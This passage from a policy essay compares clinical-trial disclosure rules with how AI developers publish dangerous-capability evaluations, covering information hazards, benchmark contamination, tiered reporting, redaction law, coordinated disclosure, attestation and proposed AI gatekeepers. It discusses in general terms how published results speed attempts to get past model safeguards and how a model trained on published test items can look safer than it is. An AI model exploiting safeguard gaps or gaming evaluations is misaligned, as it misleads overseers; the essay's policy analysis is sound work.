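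Side effects usually reach regulators as many separate cases, and a pattern can emerge while most patients are still unharmed. With a biological weapon, the first case could be the catastrophe, so waiting for incident reports is a poor way to learn that an assessment was wrong. Repeating the tests on a schedule, with the newest methods, is a closer equivalent to drug monitoring. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has some advantages over a drug company, because it can look for dangerous requests as they arrive and tighten the safeguards for every customer within hours. It can do neither for copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

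## Findings that are dangerous to publish

Anyone judging a negative finding needs to know which checkpoint the testers used, what tools it had, how they prompted it and how many attempts they made. Some of these details would also help an attacker, especially which prompts worked. Trial sponsors rarely face this conflict, so the mandate to report trial results offers little guidance on it.

The usual name for this problem comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. The paper distinguishes several types. A data hazard comes from specific content, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to ideas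 or data that are already available. For example, if a library holds a thousand papers on a subject and only one would help an attacker, a press release naming that paper saves the attacker the search.

### Why trial results are rarely dangerous

Reading a table of blood-pressure results doesn't harm a patient, and she can't use the table to harm anyone else, though she might misunderstand it. Some commenters on the draft of the 2016 trial regulation raised a similar worry about protocols, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) replied that protocols would generally improve understanding.

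Publication doesn't spoil the next trial, because a drug lowers blood pressure by the same amount whether or not the protocol is public. Some commenters feared that posting protocols would discourage volunteers. NIH avoided this by requiring the protocol only with the results, after recruitment is over.

The remaining reasons to withhold information are privacy and trade secrets. According to eCFR, a sponsor may remove personal details, trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the protocol and the statistical plan, but not anything the regulation requires elsewhere, such as the name of the drug. When NIH issued the rule that eCFR reproduces, it wrote that in its experience protocols contain no proprietary information and generally nothing about individual participants. It doesn't intend to review the redactions, though it may contact a sponsor that seems to have removed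 something required. NIH can trust sponsors to make these redactions because they still have to fill in the whole results table.

Some medical findings are dangerous to publish. A company that tries to defeat its own crush-resistant opioid tablet learns which methods work, and a full account of them would show people how to misuse the drug. But the company does this work in a laboratory without volunteers, so it isn't a clinical trial and the disclosure mandate for trials doesn't cover it. A dangerous-capability assessment has more in common with that laboratory work than with a trial.

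### How a published AI finding can do harm

Publishing test results can save attackers time, whether the results describe successes or failures. Suppose fifty ways of getting past a model's safeguards look plausible, each takes a week to try, and only one works. An attacker who tries them in random order needs about 25 weeks on average. If a report describes the one that works, he needs one week. If it instead lists forty that failed, he has ten left to try and needs five or six weeks on average. The disclosure mandate is valuable in medicine because it requires every failure to be reported, but a detailed list of failed attacks lets an attacker skip them.

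A finding can also draw attention to a model's strength without describing any method. A table that ranks five models by their knowledge of pathogens lets an attacker pick the best one. This may add little, because general benchmark scores are public and the attacker would probably start with one of the most capable models anyway. Defenders also benefit from the attention. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's results for Claude Mythos Preview gave companies a reason to fix their networks. Attention alone is therefore a weak reason for secrecy, except when a finding identifies a model with strong capabilities and poor safeguards.

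Publication can also ruin the test itself. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, so questions and answers that testers publish may end up in the training data of later models. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department for an international network of government testing bodies, calls this contamination. Suppose a model could answer 40% of a question set unaided but has memorised 30% of the questions. It will score

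0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 58%.

The guide recommends that testers hold back some of the questions. On 100 unpublished questions, this model would score about 40%, give or take five points, and the gap between that and its score on the published questions would reveal the memorising. Smaller amounts of memorising are harder to detect. If the model had memorised only 5% of the published questions, it would score 43% on them, and 100 held-back questions are too few to distinguish that from 40%.

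In this example, contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Making a model look safer than it is would be worse. A developer could train its model to refuse the published requests, and the model might still answer reworded versions. ISED also warns that developers can use released questions to generate new practice material, so testers have to withhold a large share of their questions to make much difference, though they disagree about how large.

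How long a finding has to stay secret depends on the kind of harm that publishing it could cause. A method for getting past a safeguard can be published once the developer has blocked it, but test questions have to stay secret for as long as anyone wants to use the test.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes sorting the contents of biological assessments by how widely testers should share them. The Forum, a group of AI developers that partly funded Hong and colleagues' trial, based the tiers on discussions among experts and its member companies. Under its proposal, information should be shared more widely only when there is high confidence that this won't create an information or attention hazard.

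| Tier | Who receives the information | What testers share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, field, general method, participants' background, models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings, limitations, and full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers, other developers and key vendors | Full descriptions of the threats considered, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and how testers enhanced the model |
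| 3 | Those who have to guard against the risk, such as the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data used to improve the model on a biological test, and private datasets |

The public tier requires more information than many model reports contain. Testers should publish an example question with the hazardous parts removed, such as the name of the virus. They should report human scores on the same test and each study's statistical power, and give the risk level before and after safeguards, as Bowen and colleagues also recommend.

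Depending on the result, four of the eleven public items may move to a more restricted tier: the models tested, the example tasks, the method of analysis and the main findings. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only general information, such as the overall risk level. A clinical trial sponsor, by contrast, has to fill in the same fields whether or not the drug worked.

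Some experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted argue that developers should publish more when they claim a model lacks a capability. They have a good case, because testers who found no method that works have less to hide, and outsiders need the details to check whether the search was thorough. Publishing still carries some risk, since a method that fails on this model might work on the next, and a question set about weapons is hazardous whatever the model scored.

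Disclosure that depends on the result can also reveal the result. If developers publish long reports when they find nothing and short ones when they find something, attackers can infer the finding from the length. If a study covers four well-known models and names only the three safe ones, readers can guess the fourth. Developers can avoid this by always publishing the overall finding and a fixed set of details that would be harmless even in the worst case. Extra detail about a harmless model then reveals nothing about the result that isn't already public.

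Experts disagreed most about elicitation. Many thought testers should publish how they enhanced a model, but the Forum found too little consensus to put this in the public tier. As a compromise, it suggests testers could publish how many hours they spent, or general principles such as tool use, and share the rest only within trusted networks or not at all.

The tiers are voluntary, and the Frontier Model Forum doesn't propose that anyone check whether a company has put an item in the right one. Researchers can also be more open than the tiers suggest. The Forum recommends keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies private or sharing them only within trusted networks, yet Hong and colleagues published their tasks, success counts and changes of plan. They could do so partly because they had used harmless materials.

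### Redaction in California and in the trial rules

California's SB 53 lets a developer decide what is too dangerous to publish. Under the trial regulation, a sponsor can withhold personal and commercial information on its own judgment, but has to ask the government before withholding anything else.

| | US trial regulation | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds on which the publisher may redact | Personal details, trade secrets, confidential commercial information | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws |
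| Where it may redact | Only the protocol and the statistical plan | Any document that the law makes it publish |
| What it must reveal about a redaction | No explanation required | The character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows |
| How long it must keep the full text | The redaction rule sets no period | Five years |
| Public health or national security | The sponsor must apply for a waiver | The developer decides for itself |

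Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a sponsor seeking a waiver must apply before its results are due, list each requirement it wants waived, and explain why the circumstances are extraordinary. It must still meet any requirement the government doesn't waive, and it has 30 days to appeal a refusal. This demanding procedure works because hardly any trial needs a waiver. If AI developers had to apply whenever an assessment contained something hazardous, they would apply for almost every major model, and officials would have to judge the requests quickly because the model report is due at release.

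California's rule is better than the trial regulation in one respect, because readers learn that something is missing and why. In the AGORA copy of the law, redactions must also be "necessary" to protect one of the listed interests. Under the five-year rule, the full text should still exist if a dispute arises. Separate FDA rules require drug sponsors to keep trial records for two years after the drug is approved, or after they stop supplying it for research.

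A developer that breaks the Californian law risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend's summary, *California Enacts the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53)*. But the law doesn't require developers to send the unredacted text to the state, so the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect that a redaction was unjustified.

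An elicitation method can be both a trade secret and a danger to the public. A developer could therefore cite public safety when its main worry is a competitor, and readers couldn't tell. It could more easily keep a detail private by leaving it out of the report. California's SB 53 requires only summaries, and leaving a detail out of a summary isn't a redaction, so the developer doesn't have to explain it. Trial sponsors can't do this, because the regulation lists the fields they have to fill in. SB 53's rule on redactions would be much more effective if the law also had such a list.

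### The H5N1 papers

Biologists argued publicly over redaction in 2011 and 2012. Two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Madison, Wisconsin, had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Natural H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

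In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not enforce this. *Science* replied that its decision would depend heavily on whether the government set up a way to share the missing details with scientists who needed them, for example to watch for dangerous mutations in wild birds. In January, leading flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

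Nobody set up a system for sharing the details. At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, a group of mostly flu specialists concluded that such a system would be hard to create quickly. They thought it would be better to publish both papers in full after a delay than partial versions at once. In late March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and changed its position, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revised papers made it clearer that the altered viruses were less dangerous than many had feared, and the board had also seen new evidence that knowledge of the mutations could help surveillance. Fouchier also needed a Dutch export licence before he could send his paper abroad. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

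Both sides of the debate over withholding AI findings can cite this dispute, because the board recommended redaction but both papers came out in full. It is more useful as evidence about timing and institutions. The board acted after the experiments were over, and Fouchier had already described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so people knew it was possible. Redaction then failed largely because no trusted body was ready to hold the details and decide who could see them, and the Forum's second tier depends on such a body.

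The two cases also differ in who wants secrecy. The flu researchers wanted to publish, and an outside board argued for restraint. An AI developer often has commercial reasons to publish less, so outsiders have more reason to check its claim that findings are too dangerous to share.

### Publishing after a fix

Security researchers delay publication through a routine called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the company that makes it, then publishes the details after the company has written a fix and users have installed it. Publishing at once would let attackers use the flaw before anyone had a fix, but if the finder never published, the company could ignore the flaw until an attacker discovered it.

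A deadline keeps the company from stalling. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw, or seven if attackers are already using it. If a company issues a fix within the 90 days, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install it. If the deadline passes without a fix, the team publishes anyway, apart from a short grace period when a fix is nearly ready. In July 2025, it also began testing a policy of announcing the affected company, the product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw. These announcements contain no technical details, but they work much like a clinical trial registration because the public learns that a finding exists and when to expect it.

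The Frontier Model Forum suggests something similar for AI. Testers would disclose a specific vulnerability only to the developer and others who need to know, and could share it more widely after a fix or a set period, such as 12 months. Publication would be optional, whereas Project Zero publishes by default, and that default is what puts pressure on the company.

AI findings fit this routine well when the problem is a trick for getting past safeguards on a model that runs on the developer's own servers. The developer can block the trick faster than most software companies can get users to install an update. A 12-month wait doesn't help with downloadable models, since nobody can fix the copies people have already downloaded. A dangerous capability also differs from a flaw in a safeguard. If a model has learned how to break into hospital networks, the lasting fix is for hospitals to repair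 their networks, and nobody can say when they have all done so.

Outsiders often find software flaws and can publish them over the company's objections. In a dangerous-capability assessment, the developer usually finds the problem in its own product, so it faces no such threat unless outside testers have the right to publish.

Twelve months is also a long delay when the leading model usually changes within a couple of months. A report that comes out a year late can't help anyone judge the release, but it can show whether the developer's claims at the time were honest. Before publishing, testers would have to check that the old method doesn't work on current models.

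Trial law already has a sealed form of registration. If a trial studies a medical device that the FDA hasn't yet approved or cleared, the sponsor registers on time, but NIH keeps the entry from the public until the device is approved or cleared, unless the sponsor agrees to earlier posting. An AI developer could likewise lodge its full test plan and results with a government body. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full document, a short code computed from the text. The code reveals nothing useful about the contents, but changing even one character of the document would produce a different code.

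### Sorting the contents of a report

Critics may suspect that developers use danger as an excuse to withhold findings. Readers can test this by checking which parts of a typical model report would help an attacker.

| Content | Does publishing it add danger? |
|---|---|
| Number of test items and attempts | No. A count doesn't reveal what the items were. |
| Grader agreement, or how often two graders give the same answer the same score | No. It describes the graders. |
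| Uncertainty, such as confidence intervals | No |
| The testers' financial ties to the developer | No |
| Human scores on the same test | Very little |
| Model version, and whether safeguards were on | Very little, unless the report singles out a poorly protected model |
| Elicitation effort, in hours, people and computing budget | Little, though it may suggest how cheap a success would be |
| Elicitation recipe, meaning the actual prompts, tools and further training | Yes. An attacker could reuse it. |
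| Questions and answers on hazardous subjects | Yes, and publishing them also spoils the test. |
| Which safeguards failed, and how | Yes, until the developer has fixed them |

The first seven rows include most of what a reader needs to spot a lazy assessment, and danger is a poor reason to omit any of them. ISED shows why confidence intervals matter with the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. Its score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 may be no better. A reader who knows this can judge the developer's claims more accurately but is no closer to making a weapon.

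Government testers and AI companies have different interests, but they nearly agree on what to publish and what to withhold. The Canadian guide says that testers should share as much as possible by default. It lists three exceptions: datasets with safety-critical information, lessons from adversarial testing that could help malicious people, and test sets at risk of contamination. Even for a secret dataset, it recommends that testers describe how they built and checked it, and perhaps add invented examples. The Forum's public tier similarly includes methods of analysis, human scores and limitations. Neither document supports a developer that leaves all of this out.

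Details that are safe on their own can be revealing in combination. For example, a report that testers got past a named model's safeguards in two hours without special tools doesn't describe the method, but an attacker who reads it learns that an easy one exists. The developer can withhold the exact time until it has fixed the problem, or give a range. This risk justifies editing a few figures, but not leaving out the number of attempts or the error bars.

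### What an attestation has to contain

The last three rows of the table remain a problem, because readers can't fully judge a search without them. A developer might truthfully report that eight people spent 500 hours on elicitation, even though they spent most of that time on prompts a competent attacker would have dropped after a day. An attestation can help, because an independent body sees the details the developer withholds and publicly states what it saw and concluded.

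Large clinical trials often have a similar arrangement, a data monitoring committee of independent experts who can see which group of patients is doing better while the researchers can't. After each meeting, the committee usually tells the sponsor only whether to continue, change or stop the trial, and everyone else relies on its word. Once the sponsor publishes the results, outsiders can check whether the committee's advice was sensible. A dangerous elicitation recipe may stay secret for years, so outsiders have fewer chances to check an attesting body's judgment, and the body needs stricter rules.

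An outside body that checks dangerous-capability findings needs the full records, including failed attempts, and access to a version of the model without safeguards, so that it can try to do better than the developer's own testers. It needs specialists in the relevant field, some of whom will need security clearances for work on nuclear or biological weapons. It also has to protect what it receives, because a collection of the most effective attack methods from several developers would be a very attractive target for spies and criminals.

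The body must also be free to publish an unfavourable conclusion. The "Agreements" item in a trial's results entry discloses whether a contract restricts what investigators may publish, and AI developers could disclose the same about their outside testers. The testers should also disclose who paid them, since ISED recommends that every evaluator reveal its relationship with the developer.

An attestation needs more detail than "independent experts reviewed our assessment." In a useful one, the reviewers might state that they read the transcripts of all 300 attempts, worked with the unprotected model for ten days, and reproduced the main result. They might add that the elicitation matched what a well-funded criminal group could do but probably not what a state could do, and that the developer refused to share its data for further training. SB 53 requires much less, since developers don't separately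 have to report what their outside evaluators concluded.

The value of an attestation depends on how often the attesting body refuses to give one. Suppose that half of all developers search thoroughly and half search weakly, and readers can't tell which is which. The other figures come from the earlier example of controls: a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, a detection rate of 90% for thorough searches and 30% for weak ones, and a 10% false alarm rate for both. After a negative finding with no attestation, the chance that the model is dangerous is 10%. If the body approves 95% of thorough searches and 20% of weak ones, its approval lowers that chance to about 5%. If it approves 80% of the weak searches instead, its approval lowers the chance only to about 9%. Readers therefore need to know how many assessments the body has reviewed and how many it has declined to approve.

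## Disclosure without a regulator that approves the product

An attestation is most useful when the attesting body can see everything the developer did and can refuse to sign. In the United States, the FDA holds the records of a new drug's trials, and the company can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. It is roughly true that nobody does this for AI tests for catastrophic harm, but by late 2026 governments had more power over AI releases than people often suggest.

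### What approval adds to disclosure

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as required tests combined with a regulator's veto over the next step, such as selling the product. Many rules include only one of these. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, made AI developers report some test results but gave officials no power to stop a release. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the two parts strengthen each other, because a regulator that needs the results for its own decision has reason to insist on how firms test, and firms have reason to comply.

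In the United States, a company must file its plans with the FDA before it gives an experimental drug to people, so the agency knows about the trials in advance. When the company applies to sell the drug, it must submit its relevant studies, including the failures, with data on individual patients. The FDA's statisticians can then redo the analysis. If the agency approves the drug, it publishes its reviewers' reports. The public registry, by contrast, receives only the sponsor's summary tables.

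The veto also changes what companies do long before the decision, through two incentives that Carpenter and Ezell describe. First, a firm runs more tests than it otherwise would, because the regulator usually demands more evidence than the firm would want before a launch. Second, drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company has to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug.

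Suppose an AI developer expects to earn $100 million a month from a new model and has one embarrassing test result. If it breaks California's law by hiding the result, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or about seven hours of revenue. If a regulator could hold the model back until it had seen every result, a month's delay would cost the developer $100 million. The AI Now Institute makes the same point about technology companies in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), saying they can treat fines as a budgeted expense.

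### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) shows how the FDA's files can be used to check published trial results. The team collected the agency's reviews of 12 approved antidepressants, partly through freedom of information requests. These covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The team then looked for a journal article about each trial and compared it with the FDA's judgement.

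| FDA's judgement of the trial | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the result as positive | No article found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | (same as agreeing) | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

The published articles covered 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared successful. The FDA had judged only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. The articles also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. On a standardised scale, where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one, the average benefit was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

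Journal readers couldn't have worked this out, because they had no list of the 23 unpublished trials. They also didn't know which analysis each sponsor had promised to run. The methods in the 11 misleading articles appeared to differ from those in the FDA's reviews. Most of these trials took place before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so the agency's files were the only complete record outside the companies.

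Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the authors had never submitted the unpublished trials or the journals had rejected them. They also studied only drugs that the FDA had approved, so their 74 trials don't include any for drugs that failed.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with four newer antidepressants and 30 trials. The gap in effect size between the journals and the FDA had fallen from about 0.10 to 0.05, and journal articles openly reported 7 of the 15 trials that weren't positive. Registration laws may explain part of the improvement, although journals had tightened their own rules in the same period. The researchers again needed the FDA's files to measure the improvement.

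Suppose an AI developer runs 74 dangerous-capability tests on a model and describes 51 of them in its model report. Nobody outside the company has a list that shows the other 23. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, came close to conceding this problem in September 2026 when he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

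### The FDA as a producer of information

AI Now thinks the FDA's greatest lesson for AI may be how much it has taught people about drugs. Amy Kapczynski, who advised the project, has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until the agency made companies do the research before they could sell a drug. The agency then reworked the companies' internal documents for the public, and a field of expertise grew up around them.

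Doctors and insurers can also act on this information, by declining to prescribe a drug or refusing to pay for it. AI Now calls this an important second line of defence when the official review hasn't been rigorous enough. Buyers of AI have less information, so AI Now thinks FDA-style documentation would be a big improvement even without an approval decision, because it would make companies keep records that investigators could later use.

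AI Now doesn't take a position on whether AI needs a new agency. It also criticizes the FDA because high hurdles limit competition between drug companies, staff move back and forth between the agency and industry, and company fees pay for reviews. In its view, the FDA's approach transfers best to finished applications with a defined use, such as a program that reads X-rays, and worst to the general models underneath, because nobody can list all their possible harms in advance. For those models, AI Now suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system.

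This is awkward for anyone who wants an FDA for catastrophic risks, since dangerous-capability assessments mostly test the general models.

### Why approval fits frontier AI poorly

Carpenter and Ezell ask whether frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, meets the conditions that let approval work for drugs.

Regulators need to know what they are approving. Researchers can pool data from thousands of patients who take the same drug, but an AI model's name covers a changing set of products, as the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview showed. If regulators can't say which AI systems are the same, they can't say which ones a new finding applies to.

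An AI model may also be dangerous before it is sold. A drug that fails in trials is unlikely to hurt anyone once it is shelved, but someone could steal an unreleased model. A regulator might therefore have to approve large training runs, or the data centres where they take place, as well as the product.

Regulators also need to be able to measure the risk. Drug reviewers know that many medicines strain the liver, how to detect the damage, and how to estimate its frequency from a large sample. The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for situations in which people can list the possible events but can't give them probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may be worse than that, because nobody may have imagined some of the harms. They compare red-teaming with the stress tests that regulators applied to American mortgage institutions before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall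 in house prices.

The regulator also has to know that tests are happening. A drug trial that involves hospitals, ethics boards and outside statisticians is hard to hide, but an AI developer can test a model in private and may not write down what it found. A regulator might see only some of a company's tests, see the original model but not a modified one, or never learn that the laboratory exists. Even if it sees every test, the tests can miss the danger. By contrast, American bank regulators collect hundreds or thousands of figures on each bank every quarter, and government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

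Finally, the regulator must be able to catch firms that ignore it. Selling an unapproved drug at scale is difficult because insurers check what they pay for and doctors check what they prescribe. AI developers could work in countries with looser rules. But training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre operators may notice it, and high costs may keep the number of developers small. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so an American regulator would at least know where to find most of them.

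Carpenter and Ezell regard two of these obstacles as the greatest: the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and restrictions, and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They don't conclude that approval is impossible, and American drug regulation also began without the power to block most medicines before sale. The 1906 law let officials inspect and remove products already on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reports, could help regulators learn how to define a model, which tests are informative and how firms avoid the rules.

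European drug regulation is an encouraging precedent for strengthening disclosure rules over time. European regulators once accepted summaries where US regulators wanted fuller data, much as California now accepts summaries of AI tests. They later moved towards the US standard, and many observers now consider them stricter than their US counterparts. But Carpenter and Ezell also point out that learning as you go works only when the mistakes are survivable, and the worst AI risks might not be.

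### Who can stop a model today

In an executive order dated 2 June 2026, President Trump set up a voluntary system and asked AI companies to give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. He had called off the signing of an earlier version because he didn't want officials to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

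In the same period, the government also showed that it could act without a company's agreement. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reports that the White House temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* says this "Fable 5 shutdown" showed that Washington could switch off the most powerful models overnight. The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which had a limited release, also came under government scrutiny.

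So some American officials can stop an AI model, but an export ban isn't approval in Carpenter and Ezell's sense. The government can impose one without first requiring any tests, whereas a drug company that the FDA turns down knew in advance what questions it had to answer. A ban also doesn't require the company to submit its studies or officials to publish a review.

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the testing framework under the June order had been ready by its 1 August deadline, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported on 4 August that the government hadn't disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the start date. The same day, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic,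 OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see the details. Three of them had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report citing Axios.

The criteria for which models the framework covers, and the method for testing those models' hacking ability, are available only to the developers and researchers who need them. There is a reasonable case for hiding the test questions, but the secrecy extends beyond them. On 10 September the framework was still unpublished, and CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or even say whether they took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and that the process was "productive". The public has little other information, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),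 the federal centre that tests models, has stopped publishing its research.

In California, the public gets a summary, but the developer doesn't have to submit the full results to any official. Federal testers may get the model itself, but the public gets no review.

The European Union doesn't approve general-purpose models before release either. But since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act to demand documents, test a model itself, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the provider has signed the code of practice, the AI Office can start from its model report. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

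China comes closest to requiring approval. Under rules in force since August 2023, a provider whose public AI service could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. In practice, officials can delay a launch until they are satisfied. The Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted filings for 346 services by the end of March 2025.

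The Chinese tests, though, target unacceptable content rather than dangerous capabilities. A technical standard from 2024 requires providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers are acceptable. Its list of unacceptable content covers threats to socialist values and national security, discrimination, and breaches of privacy or copyright. A model could pass these tests and still be good at hacking. The filing rules also leave out models that a developer uses only internally, and the regulator publishes the names of the services but not their test results.

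| | Tests before release | Power to stop a release | Who has the full results | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, new drugs | Required | No sale without approval | The company and the FDA | Trial results, and official reviews of approved drugs |
| US federal government, AI | Voluntary | No general veto, but an export ban is possible | The developer, and officials only for what it shares | No required publication |
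| European Union, AI | Required of providers of the riskiest models | The Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall | The developer, though the Commission can ask for them | Mostly what the provider chooses to publish |
| China, public AI services | Required, mainly on content | Officials can hold up a launch | The provider, which files its assessment with the regulator | A list of accepted services |

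### Rival designs for a gatekeeper

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that transparency laws were no longer enough. He compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, and modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Under the proposal, qualified third parties would test large models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

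Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework with his essay. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Anthropic offers several ways to give an agency power over unsafe models. In one of them, the agency could act if

- the developer hadn't completed and published the required reports,
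- the independent evaluator wasn't qualified or had a conflict of interest,
- the evaluator had too little time or access, or
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could fine the developer, forbid it to release further models until it corrects the violation, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to seek these remedies in court rather than act on its own assessment of the risk.

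This is a weaker power than the FDA's. A drug can't be sold until the FDA approves it, whereas under this option a model could be sold unless an agency or a court blocked it. But the first three grounds for action concern the quality of the record, not the danger of the model. An official can establish that a report is missing, or that an evaluator had only two days with the model, without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. This avoids part of Carpenter and Ezell's objection that nobody can measure the risk well. The ban on further releases also uses the incentive they describe, since developers usually make their money from the next model.

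In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund the body, and a board with a majority of independent experts would run it. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, every model, foreign or American, open or closed, would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. That second stage would be an approval system. TechCentral and ITPro point out that Hassabis doesn't explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers to take part.

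The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day or so. Their companies might prefer a body they fund to a federal agency they don't. The FDA has to submit its budgets to the companies whose fees it relies on, which AI Now says gives them leverage, and the same complaint applies here. A majority-independent board would help only if the companies couldn't cut off the body's funding.

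Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who asked the US Senate for FDA-like testing in 2023, supports Hassabis with conditions in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*. He credits the White House with adopting some testing before release, but says this testing lacks the transparency, independence, breadth and compulsion he considers critical.

A required review can fail to hold back a product if the company may go ahead when the reviewer misses its deadline. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology commented on a proposal that would make CAISI test models before release but wouldn't let it block them. If CAISI didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model. The institute concluded that the rule would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff and tools. American drug law once had a similar weakness. From 1938 to 1962 a company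 could sell a new drug if the FDA hadn't objected within a set period, normally 60 days. Congress then changed the law so that a company could no longer sell a drug just because the FDA hadn't objected.

Many people oppose requiring approval before a model's release. AI Now quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two advocates of light regulation, who call an FDA for algorithms a recipe for "technological stagnation". Licensing may also protect the biggest companies, which can afford the paperwork. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and gives this as one reason Anthropic didn't ask for binding rules earlier. Wrongly refusing approval also does harm, because a model that officials hold back for three months can't help a hospital or a software company in the meantime.

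Some critics object to who is calling for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that regulation should shape the market but notes that Amodei's company was winning the commercial race when he called for it to slow down. Others think the proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

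Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes five principles for a law. They now include risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor. Amodei also kept the power to block. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi stresses that Amodei presents the principles as a minimum, and thinks Anthropic's idea of good practice is still far too low.

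Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote the next day that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. American AI legislation had largely stalled by then, but Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their leaders have called for a bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The White House may still oppose it. As of early December 2026, none of these designs for a federal gatekeeper is law.

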